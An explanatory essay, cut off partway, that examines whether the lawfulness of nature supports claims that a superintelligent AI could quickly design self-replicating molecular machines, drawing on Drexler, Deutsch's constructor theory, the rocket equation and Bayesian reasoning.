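# Does the Predictability of Nature Support Strong Claims about Superintelligent AI and Nanotechnology?

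## The claim, the doubt and the terms needed to follow them

Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) claim that a superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, could design molecule-sized machines that copy themselves, and could get them built quickly. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that humanity would lose to such a system. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, a page of the book's online supplement, describes the machines as tiny factories that would run on sunlight, take their raw materials from the air, double in number every hour and group together to build things as large as power plants. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence could work out how to make them, because they believe the problem mostly requires thinking and do not expect testing to take long. They call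 this a best guess, and the book's takeover story does not depend on it.

Behind the guess is a more general belief that a capable enough designer could build almost anything the laws of physics allow, because matter follows those laws, physicists know many of them, and predictions made from them keep coming true. The doubt is that the same laws allow both plagues and stars, so neither the laws nor the success of science shows what a particular technology will do.

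Both sides start from the observation that the same atoms can form very different things. The engineer K. Eric Drexler, in *Engines of Creation* (1986, reissued as *Engines of Creation 2.0*), notes that atoms arranged one way make up homes and fresh air, and arranged another way make up ash and smoke. He infers that the laws of nature "leave plenty of room for progress". The astronomer Joseph Silk, in *Limits of Knowledge* (2019), lists stars, oceans, whales and the human brain as products of the same atoms, and emphasizes how little anyone knows about how they give rise to a mind.

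### Molecular nanotechnology

Molecular nanotechnology refers to proposed machines that would build products by placing molecules at chosen positions. In ordinary chemistry, molecules drift about in a liquid or gas until they collide and react. The proposed machine would instead hold a reactive molecule and press it against the workpiece exactly where a bond is needed. Drexler and others call this mechanosynthesis. The Foresight Institute's *Looking Forward* describes an automated factory with conveyor belts and swinging robot arms, a million times smaller and faster than a real one, in which a loose molecule would be a pollutant. A living cell also builds with molecular precision, but it is fluid and adaptable, while the factory would be rigid and preprogrammed.

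Histories of the idea usually begin with a talk that the physicist Richard Feynman gave to the American Physical Society in December 1959, published in 1960 as *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom*. He calculated that the whole *Encyclopaedia Britannica* would fit on the head of a pin if shrunk 25,000 times. At that size, each dot of ink would still cover about 1,000 atoms. He then allowed 100 atoms for each bit of information and calculated that every book in the world would fit in a speck one two-hundredth of an inch wide. To reach such scales, he imagined remote-controlled hands that build hands and tools a quarter their size, which build others a quarter of that size, and so on. At the end he considered placing atoms one by one, "within reason", since nobody can put them where they would be chemically unstable.

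The talk's influence is disputed. Physics Today's *Richard Feynman, the futurists and the nanotechnology initiative* (2010) reports one listener's memory that the physicists in the room were puzzled and took the talk's title to mean there were plenty of lousy jobs in physics. Toumey (2008), in *Reading Feynman Into Nanotechnology*, asks whether the talk inspired later work at all or whether people added it to the field's history afterward.

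According to *Nanotechnology's spring* (Works in Progress, 2022), Drexler pointed out in his first paper on nanotechnology, published in 1981, that proteins already serve the body as motors, cables and pumps. He argued that engineers who learned to design proteins could build molecular machines from them, then use those machines to make a second generation from tougher materials that work without water. Five years later, his book *Engines of Creation* brought the idea to the public. Its central device was the assembler. In *Critique of Nanotechnology*, a 1990 magazine debate with Drexler, Simson Garfinkel described the assembler as a robot arm with an onboard computer, at most a few hundred atoms across, that could copy itself. People would therefore have to build only the first one.

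Drexler set limits that popular accounts tend to omit. In a line from the book that *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* reproduces, he says assemblers "will not be able to build everything that could exist". His technical book *Nanosystems* (1992) moved away from roaming assemblers, and he now prefers the term atomically precise manufacturing, which means factories that build large objects from data files with atomic precision. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that reviewed the field in the mid-2010s, reports that Drexler considers his case for these factories stronger than his case for assemblers. *Nanosystems* still contains bold figures, including factories that make a one-kilogram object, or double the whole stock of production equipment, in under 10,000 seconds (a little less than three hours).

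The word "nanotechnology" can mislead readers because it has several meanings. Drexler says that he brought it into general use, but by 1990 Garfinkel had found a laboratory director at Cornell who used it for advanced chip-making and a chemist at MIT who used it for the synthesis of complicated molecules. The US National Nanotechnology Initiative later defined it as the control of matter between roughly 1 and 100 nanometres (a nanometre is a billionth of a metre). That definition includes fine powders for coatings, but a factory that makes them is not evidence about whether an assembler can be built.

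### Superintelligence, and why the two ideas travel together

The founding text on superintelligence is *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the mathematician I. J. Good. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design machines better than itself. Good opens the paper by stating that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

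The philosopher Nick Bostrom made "superintelligence" the usual word with his 2014 book of that title. He defines a superintelligence as a system that greatly outperforms humans in virtually all domains of interest, which rules out a program that only plays chess. Salim (2024), in *What is AI superintelligence?*, says the book contributed much to the fear that such systems might take over the world. She also reports that the industry took up the word, and that by 2024 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was saying superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away.

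Good's remark about design explains much of why superintelligence is paired with nanotechnology. If designing machines is intellectual work, then molecular machines that no human has managed to design look like a natural job for a superintelligence. Those machines would in turn give a mind inside a computer a way to act on the physical world without human factories. Yudkowsky and Soares say that this technology would give its first owner a permanent and decisive advantage. In 1986, Drexler drew the connection in the other direction, from nanotechnology to AI. According to Works in Progress, he expected that tiny machines would explore the brain from inside and that engineers could then build fast electronic copies of what the machines found, producing true AI.

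The two ideas also share an audience. Garfinkel noticed that the members of MIT's Nanotechnology Study Group were computer scientists, with hardly any chemists or physicists. He thought the idea of a machine that copies itself and puts billions of copies to work at once appealed to people familiar with recursion and parallel computing. Drexler replied that computer scientists are really engineers, who ask what people could build tomorrow, while chemists and physicists ask what they can study today. Decades later, molecular nanotechnology was still a common example in online arguments about AI. The post *For FAI: Is "Molecular Nanotechnology" putting our best foot forward?* complains of seeing "all the physics swept under the rug" in these arguments.

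### Lawful, predictable, permitted, constructible, attainable

Much of the disagreement comes from terms that are easily confused, such as lawfulness and predictability. Lawfulness means that matter follows the same rules everywhere and at all times. Predictability is how well someone with given data and computing power can calculate what matter will do. It varies with the system and the person making the calculation, while lawfulness has no degrees and does not depend on anyone's knowledge. For example, the air over a city always obeys physics, but no forecaster can say whether it will rain there on a given afternoon six weeks from now.

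Experts with every reason to be careful can badly mispredict a system that obeys the laws of physics. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) gives the example of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954. The designers expected a blast of 6 megatons and got 15, and the fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation.

This report also divides "possible" into three grades. A thing is permitted if no known law of physics forbids it. It is constructible if some sequence of physical steps leads to it from what exists now, even if nobody knows the sequence. It is attainable for a particular agent if that agent has the knowledge, tools, money and time to construct it.

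Suppose a cook has scrambled an egg and wants a raw one, in its shell, back again. A raw egg is plainly permitted, since raw eggs exist. It is also constructible from the scrambled one, because a hen that eats the scrambled egg with the rest of her feed may lay another in a day or so. Whether it is attainable depends on who wants it. A farmer with a laying hen and a day to spare can get the egg, but a cook with only a whisk, a pan and ten minutes cannot. If chickens had died out, a hen's egg would be just as permitted as before, but whether any series of steps still led to one would be an open and difficult question.

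Careful advocates respect these differences. Feynman told his audience that he would discuss what the laws of physics allow and leave aside how to do it. Yudkowsky and Soares remark that a one-kilogram sphere of flawless diamond is easy to describe on paper but harder to synthesize. They also grant that the first AI systems smarter than humans might not be able to build what physics allows.

### The inference in five steps

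Advocates rarely write their argument out in full. Put in order, it runs as follows.

1. Nature is lawful.
2. Physicists already know most of its laws at the scale that matters here, the scale of atoms and molecules.
3. Those laws permit self-copying molecular machines.
4. A clever enough designer could find a working design mostly by thinking, with little trial and error.
5. A superintelligence would find that design and get it built.

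Each step can be wrong even if the earlier ones are right. Steps 1 and 2 are about the world and what physicists know of it, step 3 is about what is permitted, and step 5 is about what one agent that does not exist yet could attain.

Advocates support step 3 in two main ways. One is an existence proof, an argument that something is possible because nature already contains an example of it. Their example is the living cell, which is full of molecular machinery and copies itself. The other is what Drexler calls exploratory engineering, which uses known physics to show what future tools could build, with wide safety margins in place of detailed designs. *Nanosystems*, for example, analyses computers made of sliding diamond rods because in 1992 their behaviour was easier to calculate than that of electronic ones. To get from step 3 towards step 5, some advocates add the physicist David Deutsch's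 principle that anything the laws of physics permit is technologically possible, given the right knowledge.

Critics seldom address step 1, and few dispute step 2. Feynman treated step 2 as a condition, saying he was describing what people could do "if the laws are what we think".

The main critics of step 3 have been chemists. Rick Danheiser of MIT told Garfinkel that some structures in Drexler's drawings for a mechanical computer could not possibly exist, although he wanted people to take the ideas seriously. Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, disputed Drexler's proposals in a published exchange of letters. The Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, reported that it had seen no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that such machines are possible. The physicist Philip Moriarty raised a narrower doubt with Open Philanthropy, that the method would work with only a limited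 range of materials. Most of the five people Open Philanthropy consulted thought some form of atomically precise manufacturing was plausible in principle, but the organization found no scientific consensus.

Richard Jones, another physicist, has written for years against inflated expectations in this field, as Dale Carrico noted in *Richard Jones on My Critique of Transhumanist/Singularitarian Futurisms* (2015). Jones doubts that anyone could get from soft machines, made of biological molecules in water, to the hard ones in *Nanosystems*. His objection applies to the move from step 3, where the machine is only permitted, to step 4, where it is assumed to be constructible. None of the five steps justifies that move.

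Other critics dispute step 4 without taking a position on the physics. According to Open Philanthropy's summary, a review by the US National Academy of Sciences identified no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations but did not accept them as a reliable guide to the speed, error rates or efficiency of future systems. The post *Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* takes no position on whether such machines are feasible, but argues that even a superintelligence could not make them at the first attempt. That also counts against step 5. Another objection to step 5 concerns how far ahead any mind can predict events. *Visualizing the Cosmic All*, a post from the Foresight Institute, which works on nanotechnology, likens talk of an all-conquering superintelligence to the novels of E. E. Smith, whose superhuman races can predict events years in advance.

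The rules-of-matter argument, the one about plagues and stars, is an objection to inferring the later steps from steps 1 and 2. Critics who use it can accept that nature is lawful and that science works, but still ask for specific evidence, meaning evidence that would look different if the particular claim were false. A working component of an assembler would qualify, and so would a serious but failed attempt to build one.

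## From "nature obeys laws" to "it can be built"

The physicist David Deutsch gives the most direct argument from the lawfulness of nature to a claim about what people can build, in a passage from *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that the blog post *Travelling at the speed of light* reproduces. Deutsch argues that some conceivable transformations of physical objects, such as sending a message faster than light, never happen because a law of physics forbids them. Others happen by themselves, as when hydrogen in the early universe collapsed into stars. The rest happen only where the necessary knowledge exists, whether in genes, where it turns air and water into trees, or in brains, where it turns raw materials into radio telescopes. He concludes that someone with the right knowledge could achieve any transformation that the laws of nature don't forbid in a given time and with given resources.

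Deutsch argues for this by contradiction. Suppose there were a third kind of transformation, which no law forbids but no technology could ever achieve, whatever anyone knew. Every attempt at it would fail, which would be a testable regularity in nature. Deutsch holds that every regularity has an explanation, and this one's would be a law of nature or a consequence of one. A law would then forbid the transformation after all, so there can be no third kind.

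Deutsch (2012), in *Constructor Theory*, deals with two obvious replies. The first is that some things may never happen because nobody bothers. Perhaps no one will ever carve a life-size whale out of butter, but that would not make the carving impossible. The second is that people sometimes lack the knowledge or the wealth. Deutsch calls such obstacles parochial and does not count them either. The only obstacle that counts is one that would remain no matter what anyone knew, and a true statement that such an obstacle exists would itself be a law.

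The proof depends on the premise that every regularity has an explanation. Philosophers who think that laws merely summarize what happens would reject that premise, and Deutsch accepts that his theory is incompatible with their view. Even if the premise is true, the proof shows only that an assembler either is forbidden by the laws of nature or can be built, without showing which. The laws Deutsch has in mind include any that nobody has discovered. Advocates of molecular machines can show at most that no known law forbids them. An undiscovered law, or an unnoticed consequence of the known laws, might still forbid them.

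### Constructor theory

Deutsch has tried to turn the dichotomy into a new way of writing physics. Physicists usually state a law so that they can calculate the later state of a system from an earlier one. Deutsch would instead state which transformations can be caused, which cannot, and why. The basic principle in *Constructor Theory of Information* (2014) is that all other laws of physics can be stated this way. His example is an inventor with a perpetual motion machine. If an engineer says the machine will fail because one axle exerts too little torque on a wheel, the inventor may try to improve the axle. If the engineer says that any such machine would violate the conservation of energy, the inventor can stop. Both explanations are true, but the second rules out far more designs.

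The theory's name comes from the constructor, which is anything that can cause a transformation and still be able to cause it again. Catalysts, living cells and car factories all come close. Deutsch points out that random jostling would, at an extremely low rate, assemble a car from its parts, but the parts would rust away long before that, so in practice a car needs a factory. He calls a task possible if the laws of nature set no limit, short of perfection, on how accurately something could perform it or how well that thing could keep its ability to do so.

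This definition is stricter than "no equation forbids it". According to *Counterfactuals in Macroscopic Quantum Physics* (2025), the equations of motion can allow a change that is still an impossible task, because nothing could bring it about reliably and repeatedly without some irreducible effect on its surroundings. Deutsch would also class an assembler's work as impossible if the laws allowed the assembler to keep running once it existed, but allowed no way of making the first one from naturally occurring materials. He calls a task that includes all these preliminaries "pharaonic", after the biblical pharaoh who made his slaves find their own materials for bricks.

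Deutsch's definition of "possible" distinguishes between a machine that physical law permits and one that can be built. An advocate of nanotechnology therefore cannot use his principle to conclude that a machine can be built merely because physical law permits it. The advocate first has to show that there is a route to the first machine.

Deutsch lists molecular assemblers, along with controlled fusion and human immortality, among the tasks whose possibility people dispute. He says these disputes have so far had more to do with the participants' intuitions than with science. According to him, current physics can show that a task is impossible, but it cannot show that one is possible until someone has designed a constructor for it. Anyone who claims to know earlier that a task is possible must be relying, at least implicitly, on a principle of the kind he hopes to find.

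Deutsch conjectures that any network of possible tasks is itself a possible task, provided that the output of each task is an acceptable input for the next. This principle would help the advocates. If it is true, and every step in a molecular factory is possible, then so is the work of the whole factory. But Deutsch allows in his conclusion that the principle may be only an approximation. He also asks how large the smallest universal constructor would be, a machine that someone could program to perform every possible task. If it is the size of a molecule, he thinks it may become the centrepiece of nanotechnology. If it is much larger, general-purpose nanotechnology will always depend on large equipment for control and support.

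Constructor theory is still a research programme. In *Not everything that can happen does happen*, Ball (2021) reviewed a book on it by Deutsch's collaborator Chiara Marletto. He thought the ideas were promising, but he found too few examples of concrete advantages and too little attention to physicists pursuing similar goals in other ways. *Tests of constructor theory* (2026) defends the programme by arguing that notions such as information and reliable construction depend on what could happen, which equations of motion do not fully capture. That may be a good reason to pursue the theory, but it does not show whether an assembler is possible.

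### Exploratory engineering

If someone must design a machine before we can use present physics to show that it is possible, then advocates of molecular machines need a design. Drexler's exploratory engineering is meant to supply one for machines that nobody can build yet. Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009) quotes a post in which he compares it to the first phase of ordinary engineering, when engineers work out a concept before they draw any parts. But exploratory engineers want to learn what a future technology could do at a minimum, rather than to make a product.

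The method's three rules, which Goodreads' *Radical Abundance Quotes* takes from Drexler's 2013 book, are to explore systems that current tools cannot build, to ask only questions that current science can answer, and to think like an engineer. Drexler means the last rule to describe an attitude to uncertainty that differs from a scientist's. A physical theory covers all systems of some kind, so one counterexample can refute it. An engineer only has to show that at least one working system could exist, so one successful design is enough, however many others fail.

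This gives Drexler an answer to critics who say that the behaviour of molecules is too hard to predict. He only has to predict the behaviour of the structures he uses, and he can choose stiff, regular ones that are easy to calculate. The resulting machine may be much worse than what later engineers would build, but he only wants to show that something at least this good is possible.

Safety margins cover the remaining errors. Drexler imagines predictions that are wrong by as much as 10 percent for reasons nobody understands. This would puzzle a scientist, but an engineer can allow for it with a 50 percent margin. A beam designed to be 50 percent stronger than necessary will still hold if it turns out 10 percent weaker than calculated. The method therefore assumes that known physics applies to the proposed machine, that the designer has found every important way it could fail, and that the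 errors are smaller than the margins.

The second assumption is the most vulnerable. A margin protects against small errors in the designer's calculations, but much less against something the designer left out altogether, such as an unwanted chemical reaction between two parts. Making the parts 50 percent stronger would not stop them from reacting. So even if the method is sound, how well Drexler's own designs stand up to heat and chemistry depends on the designs themselves.

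Exploratory engineering also leaves some questions open by design. The Oxford Martin School's *Physical Law and the Future of Nanotechnology* (2013), the announcement of a lecture by Drexler, describes the range of questions that such a method can answer as "limited yet illuminating". The method can answer only some questions about cost. Drexler adds up raw materials and energy to estimate that a mature molecular factory would make goods for about twenty cents per kilogram, adjusted for their lower weight. This estimate covers running a factory that already exists. The cost of developing the first one can't be calculated from materials and energy.

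Exploratory engineering cannot predict when advanced nanotechnology will arrive. Drexler warned against relying on nanotechnology to remove carbon dioxide from the air because the time needed to reach these technologies "is unknown", according to the Oxford Martin School's *Don't count on nanotechnology to find the 'fix' for C02 emissions*. The method can partly address the path to the first machine. The same article describes how exploratory engineers can look slightly beyond present technology, ask what people could build with the result, and repeat the process. *Nanosystems* also has a chapter on paths to molecular manufacturing, according to the contents list in *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*. But a calculation that a finished factory would work does not depend on any of these paths, so it gives no evidence that one of them leads to the factory.

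In *My Critique Of Drexler* (2013), the economist Robin Hanson writes that little in *Nanosystems* is likely to be very wrong, but he disagrees with Drexler about what to expect. He complains that Drexler argues carefully that advanced nanotechnology is possible but then discusses its social effects as if it would arrive suddenly. Hanson's rough guess was that the world had come 10 to 30 percent of the way in the 27 years since *Engines of Creation*, which suggested to him that the rest would take another one to three centuries. He noted that Drexler's conclusions would also be consistent with much slower progress, lasting millennia. One reader objected that machine intelligence could speed things up. The same physical analysis is consistent with all of these dates, so Hanson's point holds whichever estimate is right.

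### The rocket equation

Drexler's favourite precedent is spaceflight, a good one because anyone can check the arithmetic. In 1903 the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky argued that rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) counts this as a success of exploratory engineering because the first rocket reached space 41 years later.

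A rocket moves by throwing mass backward. Each time it expels a little exhaust, conservation of momentum requires the rest of the rocket to gain speed in the other direction. The gain equals the exhaust speed multiplied by the fraction of the rocket's current mass that has just left. As the rocket burns its propellant (the fuel and the oxygen to burn it with), it gets lighter, so each further kilogram of exhaust adds more speed than the one before. Adding up all these small gains produces Tsiolkovsky's equation:

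Δv = vₑ ln(m₀/m₁)

Here Δv is the total gain in speed, vₑ is the exhaust speed relative to the rocket, m₀ is the mass at launch and m₁ is the mass after the last propellant has burned. The natural logarithm, ln, grows very slowly, which makes spaceflight hard. To double its gain in speed with the same engine, a rocket has to square its mass ratio, m₀/m₁.

Reaching a low orbit takes about 9.4 km/s. Most of that is the orbital speed, and the rest makes up for losses to gravity and air resistance. A rocket that burns liquid hydrogen with liquid oxygen can have an exhaust speed of about 4.4 km/s. Its mass ratio, the fueled mass divided by the mass when the tanks are empty, has to be about 8.5, so a 100-tonne rocket would have to weigh just under 12 tonnes when empty. With an exhaust speed of 3.0 km/s, typical of kerosene and oxygen, the ratio rises to about 23 and the final weight falls to 4.4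 tonnes. At 1 km/s, a high estimate for gunpowder, the ratio is about 12,000, and the tanks, engine and payload together could weigh only 8 kilograms. Tsiolkovsky concluded that liquid fuels would work and gunpowder would not.

The equation shows that orbit is permitted, but whether anyone can make tanks and engines that light depends on the strength of metals, the pressure in the tanks and the heat in the engine, none of which appears in the equation. Suppose, for illustration, that engineers expect tanks and engines to weigh 10 percent as much as the propellant they serve. The table gives the payload that a 100-tonne rocket could then put into orbit, and what happens if the true figure is 15 percent. In the two-stage designs, each stage supplies half the speed, and the rocket drops the first stage once it is empty.

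| Design | Payload if tanks and engines weigh 10% of propellant | Payload if they weigh 15% |
|---|---|---|
| One stage, exhaust at 3.0 km/s | Does not reach orbit | Does not reach orbit |
| One stage, exhaust at 4.4 km/s | 3.0 tonnes | Does not reach orbit |
| Two stages, exhaust at 3.0 km/s | 1.7 tonnes | 0.8 tonnes |
| Two stages, exhaust at 4.4 km/s | 7.7 tonnes | 6.0 tonnes |

The single-stage hydrogen rocket works on paper, but not if the estimate of its structural weight is off by 50%. The two-stage kerosene rocket carries less but would still work with the same error. An exploratory engineer would therefore base the claim that orbit is possible on the two-stage design. The Soviet rocket that launched Sputnik in 1957 roughly matched that design, since it burned kerosene and dropped four boosters on the way up.

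Spaceflight supports Drexler's method, but the method needed more than the law of motion to succeed. Drexler says engineers could estimate the strength and weight of large aluminium structures with reasonable accuracy before anyone could make them. Small rockets were also already flying. An advocate who applies this precedent to molecular machines has to show that chemists know the corresponding facts about molecular parts equally well.

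Epoch AI adds a second success, Arthur C. Clarke's proposal to relay signals around the world through three satellites above the equator, which was about 19 years ahead of its time. But it admits that it chose its examples to make a point, and that the record might look much less impressive if all the failed attempts were visible. These two successes show that the method can work, but they are not enough to estimate how often it does.

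### What Yudkowsky claimed in 2007

Rockets of some kind had existed for centuries before Tsiolkovsky, but nobody had seen a molecular factory when Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote *Is Molecular Nanotechnology "Scientific"?* (2007). He asks whether it is reasonable to believe in such a factory, in reply to people who called the idea pseudoscience because no experiment had confirmed it. His test case is the claim that someone could build diamond-like machines that repair living cells.

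Yudkowsky answers with the example of the Wright brothers. Every powered flying machine before theirs had crashed, so someone could have inferred that the next one would too. He calls this a surface generalization, a verbal summary of what people have seen so far. A deeper, quantitative theory of aerodynamics would explain exactly how the earlier machines crashed and also predict that the Wrights' machine would fly. In his view, "no one has ever seen a nanomachine" is another surface generalization, and is not grounds for rejecting the physical models that engineers use to simulate a molecular gear. He imagines Drexler telling critics of such a simulation that they must either find a flaw in its algorithm or admit to inventing new physics.

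This is a good answer to the charge of pseudoscience. A prediction from well-tested laws deserves more belief than a whim, even when it is about something new. But the essay oversimplifies the Wright example. The brothers' gliders of 1900 and 1901 produced less lift than they had expected from published figures, so they built a wind tunnel to measure wing shapes themselves. The laws of motion were right, but the numbers engineers needed to apply them were wrong. The critic of the gear also has a third option, which is to accept that the simulation shows accurately how the gear would turn but object that nobody has a way to make it.

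Yudkowsky does not claim to be certain about nanofactories. He says that belief in them will not be scientific until someone builds one. He reserves "scientific" for beliefs that have met especially strict standards, and uses "rational" for whatever the evidence makes most likely. He notes that nobody had calculated the synthesis and behaviour of a whole nanofactory atom by atom. The case for it rested on abstract, qualitative reasoning, which sometimes goes wrong even when it starts from the best available theories. He concludes that the possibility of diamond-like nanosystems is a best guess and "merely rational". He considers it irrational to declare them impossible without a reason, but he accepts that someone could criticize Drexler from within known physics, and that Drexler's argument may have a hidden flaw.

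That is a moderate position, and it concerns only whether such machines are possible, so it does not support the later guess by Yudkowsky and Soares that a superintelligence could do without long testing. Someone could accept everything in the 2007 essay and still think the first nanofactory will take two centuries of laboratory work.

Some readers who commented on the essay wanted a firmer link to experiment. One said he would believe Drexler's scaling laws when they continued curves that experimenters had already established, because a trend often holds for a while and then runs into a competing effect. Another proposed asking of any unbuilt technology whether something like it already exists, whether anyone understands that thing, and whether current tools can approach it without new concepts. He used this test to compare Drexler's nanotechnology to flight in 1900 and artificial intelligence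 to flight in 1200. Asked again years later, he said his own research had made him more optimistic about understanding and creating intelligence. His test is useful, but the result depends on what the person applying it knows at the time.

### What "given the right knowledge" leaves open

Deutsch's principle seems to go further than Yudkowsky's essay, because on that principle people can achieve whatever the laws of physics do not forbid, given the right knowledge. But the principle leaves out the time and effort needed to get that knowledge. For example, anyone who knows a safe's six-digit combination can open it in ten seconds. A burglar who does not know it, and who needs ten seconds for each attempt, may have to try a million combinations, which would take almost four months of nonstop work. The laws of physics are the same for both people, so the difference in time comes from what they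 know.

Deutsch could reply that his principle already accounts for limits, since it covers transformations "in a given time with given resources". He is right that a limit can be written into the task, and he does this himself with the task of turning a mass of hydrogen into a larger mass of gold. Relativity sets a minimum for the energy this takes, and he presumes that no real machine could come close to that minimum. On a chart of mass against energy, a line would therefore separate the possible tasks from the impossible ones.

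In the same way, "build an assembler" and "build an assembler within two years, starting from today's laboratories and knowledge" are different tasks, and the first could be possible even if the second is not. Deutsch's dichotomy applies to both, but to find out whether the second is possible, someone would have to estimate how many experiments it needs, how long each takes and how many can run at once. The argument about superintelligence depends on the second kind of task, because a machine that needed several centuries to build assemblers would not have the quick and decisive advantage that advocates describe.

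In Epoch AI's view, writers on AI have thought hard about how capable future systems might be but have rarely worked out how difficult a particular technology is to develop. Epoch proposes defining the technology precisely, stating what the AI systems can do and what equipment they control, and then estimating how long development would take. Its writers could name only one public example, Damon Binder's study of energy after the arrival of human-level AI. Binder designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with abundant robot labour and found that it could double in size within weeks. Epoch's writers knew of no similar study for nanotechnology.

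Deutsch's views on AI also differ from those of the people who borrow his principle. Quillette's *The Unconstrained Vision of David Deutsch* explains that he follows the philosopher Karl Popper in holding that knowledge grows when people make guesses and then find the errors in them. On this view, no method or amount of intelligence guarantees that a guess is right. If so, a superintelligence would also have to make mistakes and correct them, and when it designed new machines, some of the mistakes would probably show up only when it built something.

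In *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch goes further and argues that people are already universal explainers, able in principle to understand anything that any other mind could understand. An artificial mind might be faster or have more memory, but he thinks people can make up the difference with computers. On his account, there is no higher kind of intelligence that could control matter more easily than people can. An advocate could accept this and reply that speed is enough. If two groups of minds can both find the right knowledge, but one needs a year and the other a century, the faster group would have the machines 99 years earlier.

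## The same laws permit plagues and stars

Deutsch and Drexler both try to work out what particular laws imply for particular machines. Many popular arguments appeal instead to the success of science in general. Richard Jones gives an example in *We will have the power of the gods*, a blog post about a television series by the physicist Michio Kaku. According to Kaku, people are passing from an age of scientific discovery to an age of "scientific mastery", in which they will be able to mould nature almost as they wish. Jones answers that scientists have barely begun to understand large areas that these technologies depend on.

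The rules-of-matter argument goes further than Jones's answer, because it would hold even if physicists knew every law of nature. It has four premises:

1. All matter follows one set of physical rules.
2. Those rules allow plagues, stars and a vast number of other things that behave in very different ways.
3. A fact that holds equally for all of these things cannot show which of them a new arrangement of matter will resemble.
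4. The existence of the rules, and the general success of scientists in using them, are facts of this kind.

It follows that neither fact shows what a particular technology will do.

The second premise is true because an outcome depends on the amount and arrangement of matter as well as on the laws. Hydrogen from a burst balloon spreads through the room, while a cold cloud of hydrogen thousands of times the Sun's mass can collapse and form stars. Gravity follows the same law in both places, but the pull between the hydrogen molecules in the room is far too weak to matter.

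Some things are much easier to predict than others, as Nick Bostrom, who takes both superintelligence and nanotechnology seriously, grants in *The Future of Humanity*. Astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead, but that is no reason to expect that a new drug will work. This difference weakens a possible objection to the fourth premise, that scientists' success seems to be a reason to trust their predictions about new machines.

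Yudkowsky also accepts part of the argument. He writes in *Is Molecular Nanotechnology "Scientific"?* that "on higher levels of organization, new things happen all the time", even though the basic laws stay the same. He aims the remark at sceptics, but it applies equally to enthusiasts, because stable laws do not show which new things will happen.

The argument has less force against a calculation about a particular part, such as a molecular bearing. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* reports a much broader claim from the early literature, that assemblers could "build almost anything that the laws of nature allow to exist". An advocate of that claim would need evidence about far more than bearings.

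### The argument in numbers

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief when new evidence comes in, makes the argument more exact. It uses odds, so a 10 percent chance becomes odds of 1 to 9. The rule is:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the machine is feasible ÷ probability of the evidence if it is not)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. If it equals 1, the evidence changes nothing.

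Suppose, using illustrative numbers throughout, that someone gives a proposed molecular machine a 10 percent chance of being feasible. Learning that nature is lawful leaves the chance at 10 percent, because nature would be lawful whether or not the machine could work. The person then learns that no known law forbids the machine. If that is twice as likely when the machine is feasible as when it isn't, the odds rise from 1:9 to 2:9, or about 18 percent. Finally, a laboratory builds a working component. If that is ten times as likely when the machine is feasible, the odds rise to 20:9, or about 69 percent.

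The table repeats the calculation for people who start with other opinions. Each row includes the evidence from the rows above it.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Starting at 1% | Starting at 10% | Starting at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nature is lawful | 1 | 1% | 10% | 50% |
| No known law forbids the machine | 2 | 2% | 18% | 67% |
| A component works | 10 | 17% | 69% | 95% |

The ratio of 2 in the second row assumes that if the machine is not feasible, the reason is equally likely to be one that known laws already reveal or one that nobody has noticed. If the machine is feasible and the known laws are correct, those laws are certain not to forbid it. If chemists had examined the design closely enough to catch nine out of ten fatal flaws, the statement that no known law forbids the machine would be ten times as likely for a feasible machine as for an infeasible one. That alone would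 raise a 10 percent chance of feasibility to 53 percent. The harder people have looked for a conflict with the laws, the stronger the statement is as evidence.

The New Atlantis' *The Nanotechnology Revolution* quotes Feynman's view, from his 1959 talk, that the principles of physics "do not speak against" moving things atom by atom, and his further remark that this was a development "which I think cannot be avoided". The second remark is much stronger. He was right about moving atoms. In 1989, physicists at IBM pushed 35 xenon atoms across a cold metal surface to spell the company's initials. But many other things that physics allowed in 1959 have still not happened, so his success does not make it safe to infer that something will happen because physics allows it.

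The lack of a molecular factory is also weaker evidence against feasibility than it may look. One reader of Jones's post points out that people had put almost no effort into molecular nanotechnology, so the lack of results was unsurprising. If nobody tries to build a machine, nobody will have one whether or not it is feasible, so by Bayes' rule its absence doesn't change the probability that it is feasible. A serious attempt that failed would lower that probability. Suppose such an attempt would fail half the time if the machine were feasible and every time if it were not. The likelihood ratio is then one half, and a failure would lower the 69 percent in the example to about 53 percent.

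The example also depends on what "feasible" means. A working component might be ten times as likely if someone can eventually build the whole machine, but only slightly more likely if someone can build it within twenty years.

### What a star proves

Even before anyone understood stars, they were the best evidence that fusion, in which light atomic nuclei join to form heavier ones, can release enormous amounts of energy. In the 1860s, the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, calculated that chemical reactions could keep the Sun shining for only a few thousand years. He therefore assumed that its heat came from contraction under gravity, which could last for tens of millions of years. Geologists thought the Earth was much older than that. Thomson allowed that there might be unknown energy sources, and fusion turned out to be one. A kilogram of hydrogen fusing into helium releases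 about 14 million times as much energy as a kilogram of burning petrol.

A star fuses hydrogen under conditions that no engineer can copy. Hydrogen nuclei are positively charged, so they repel each other and fuse only if they collide at high speed, which requires great heat. Hot gas expands unless something holds it together. In a star, gravity squeezes the gas, which heats it, and then keeps it in place for billions of years. This takes at least about 0.08 times the mass of the Sun, or roughly 80 times the mass of Jupiter. A smaller ball of gas stops shrinking before its centre gets hot enough for lasting hydrogen fusion.

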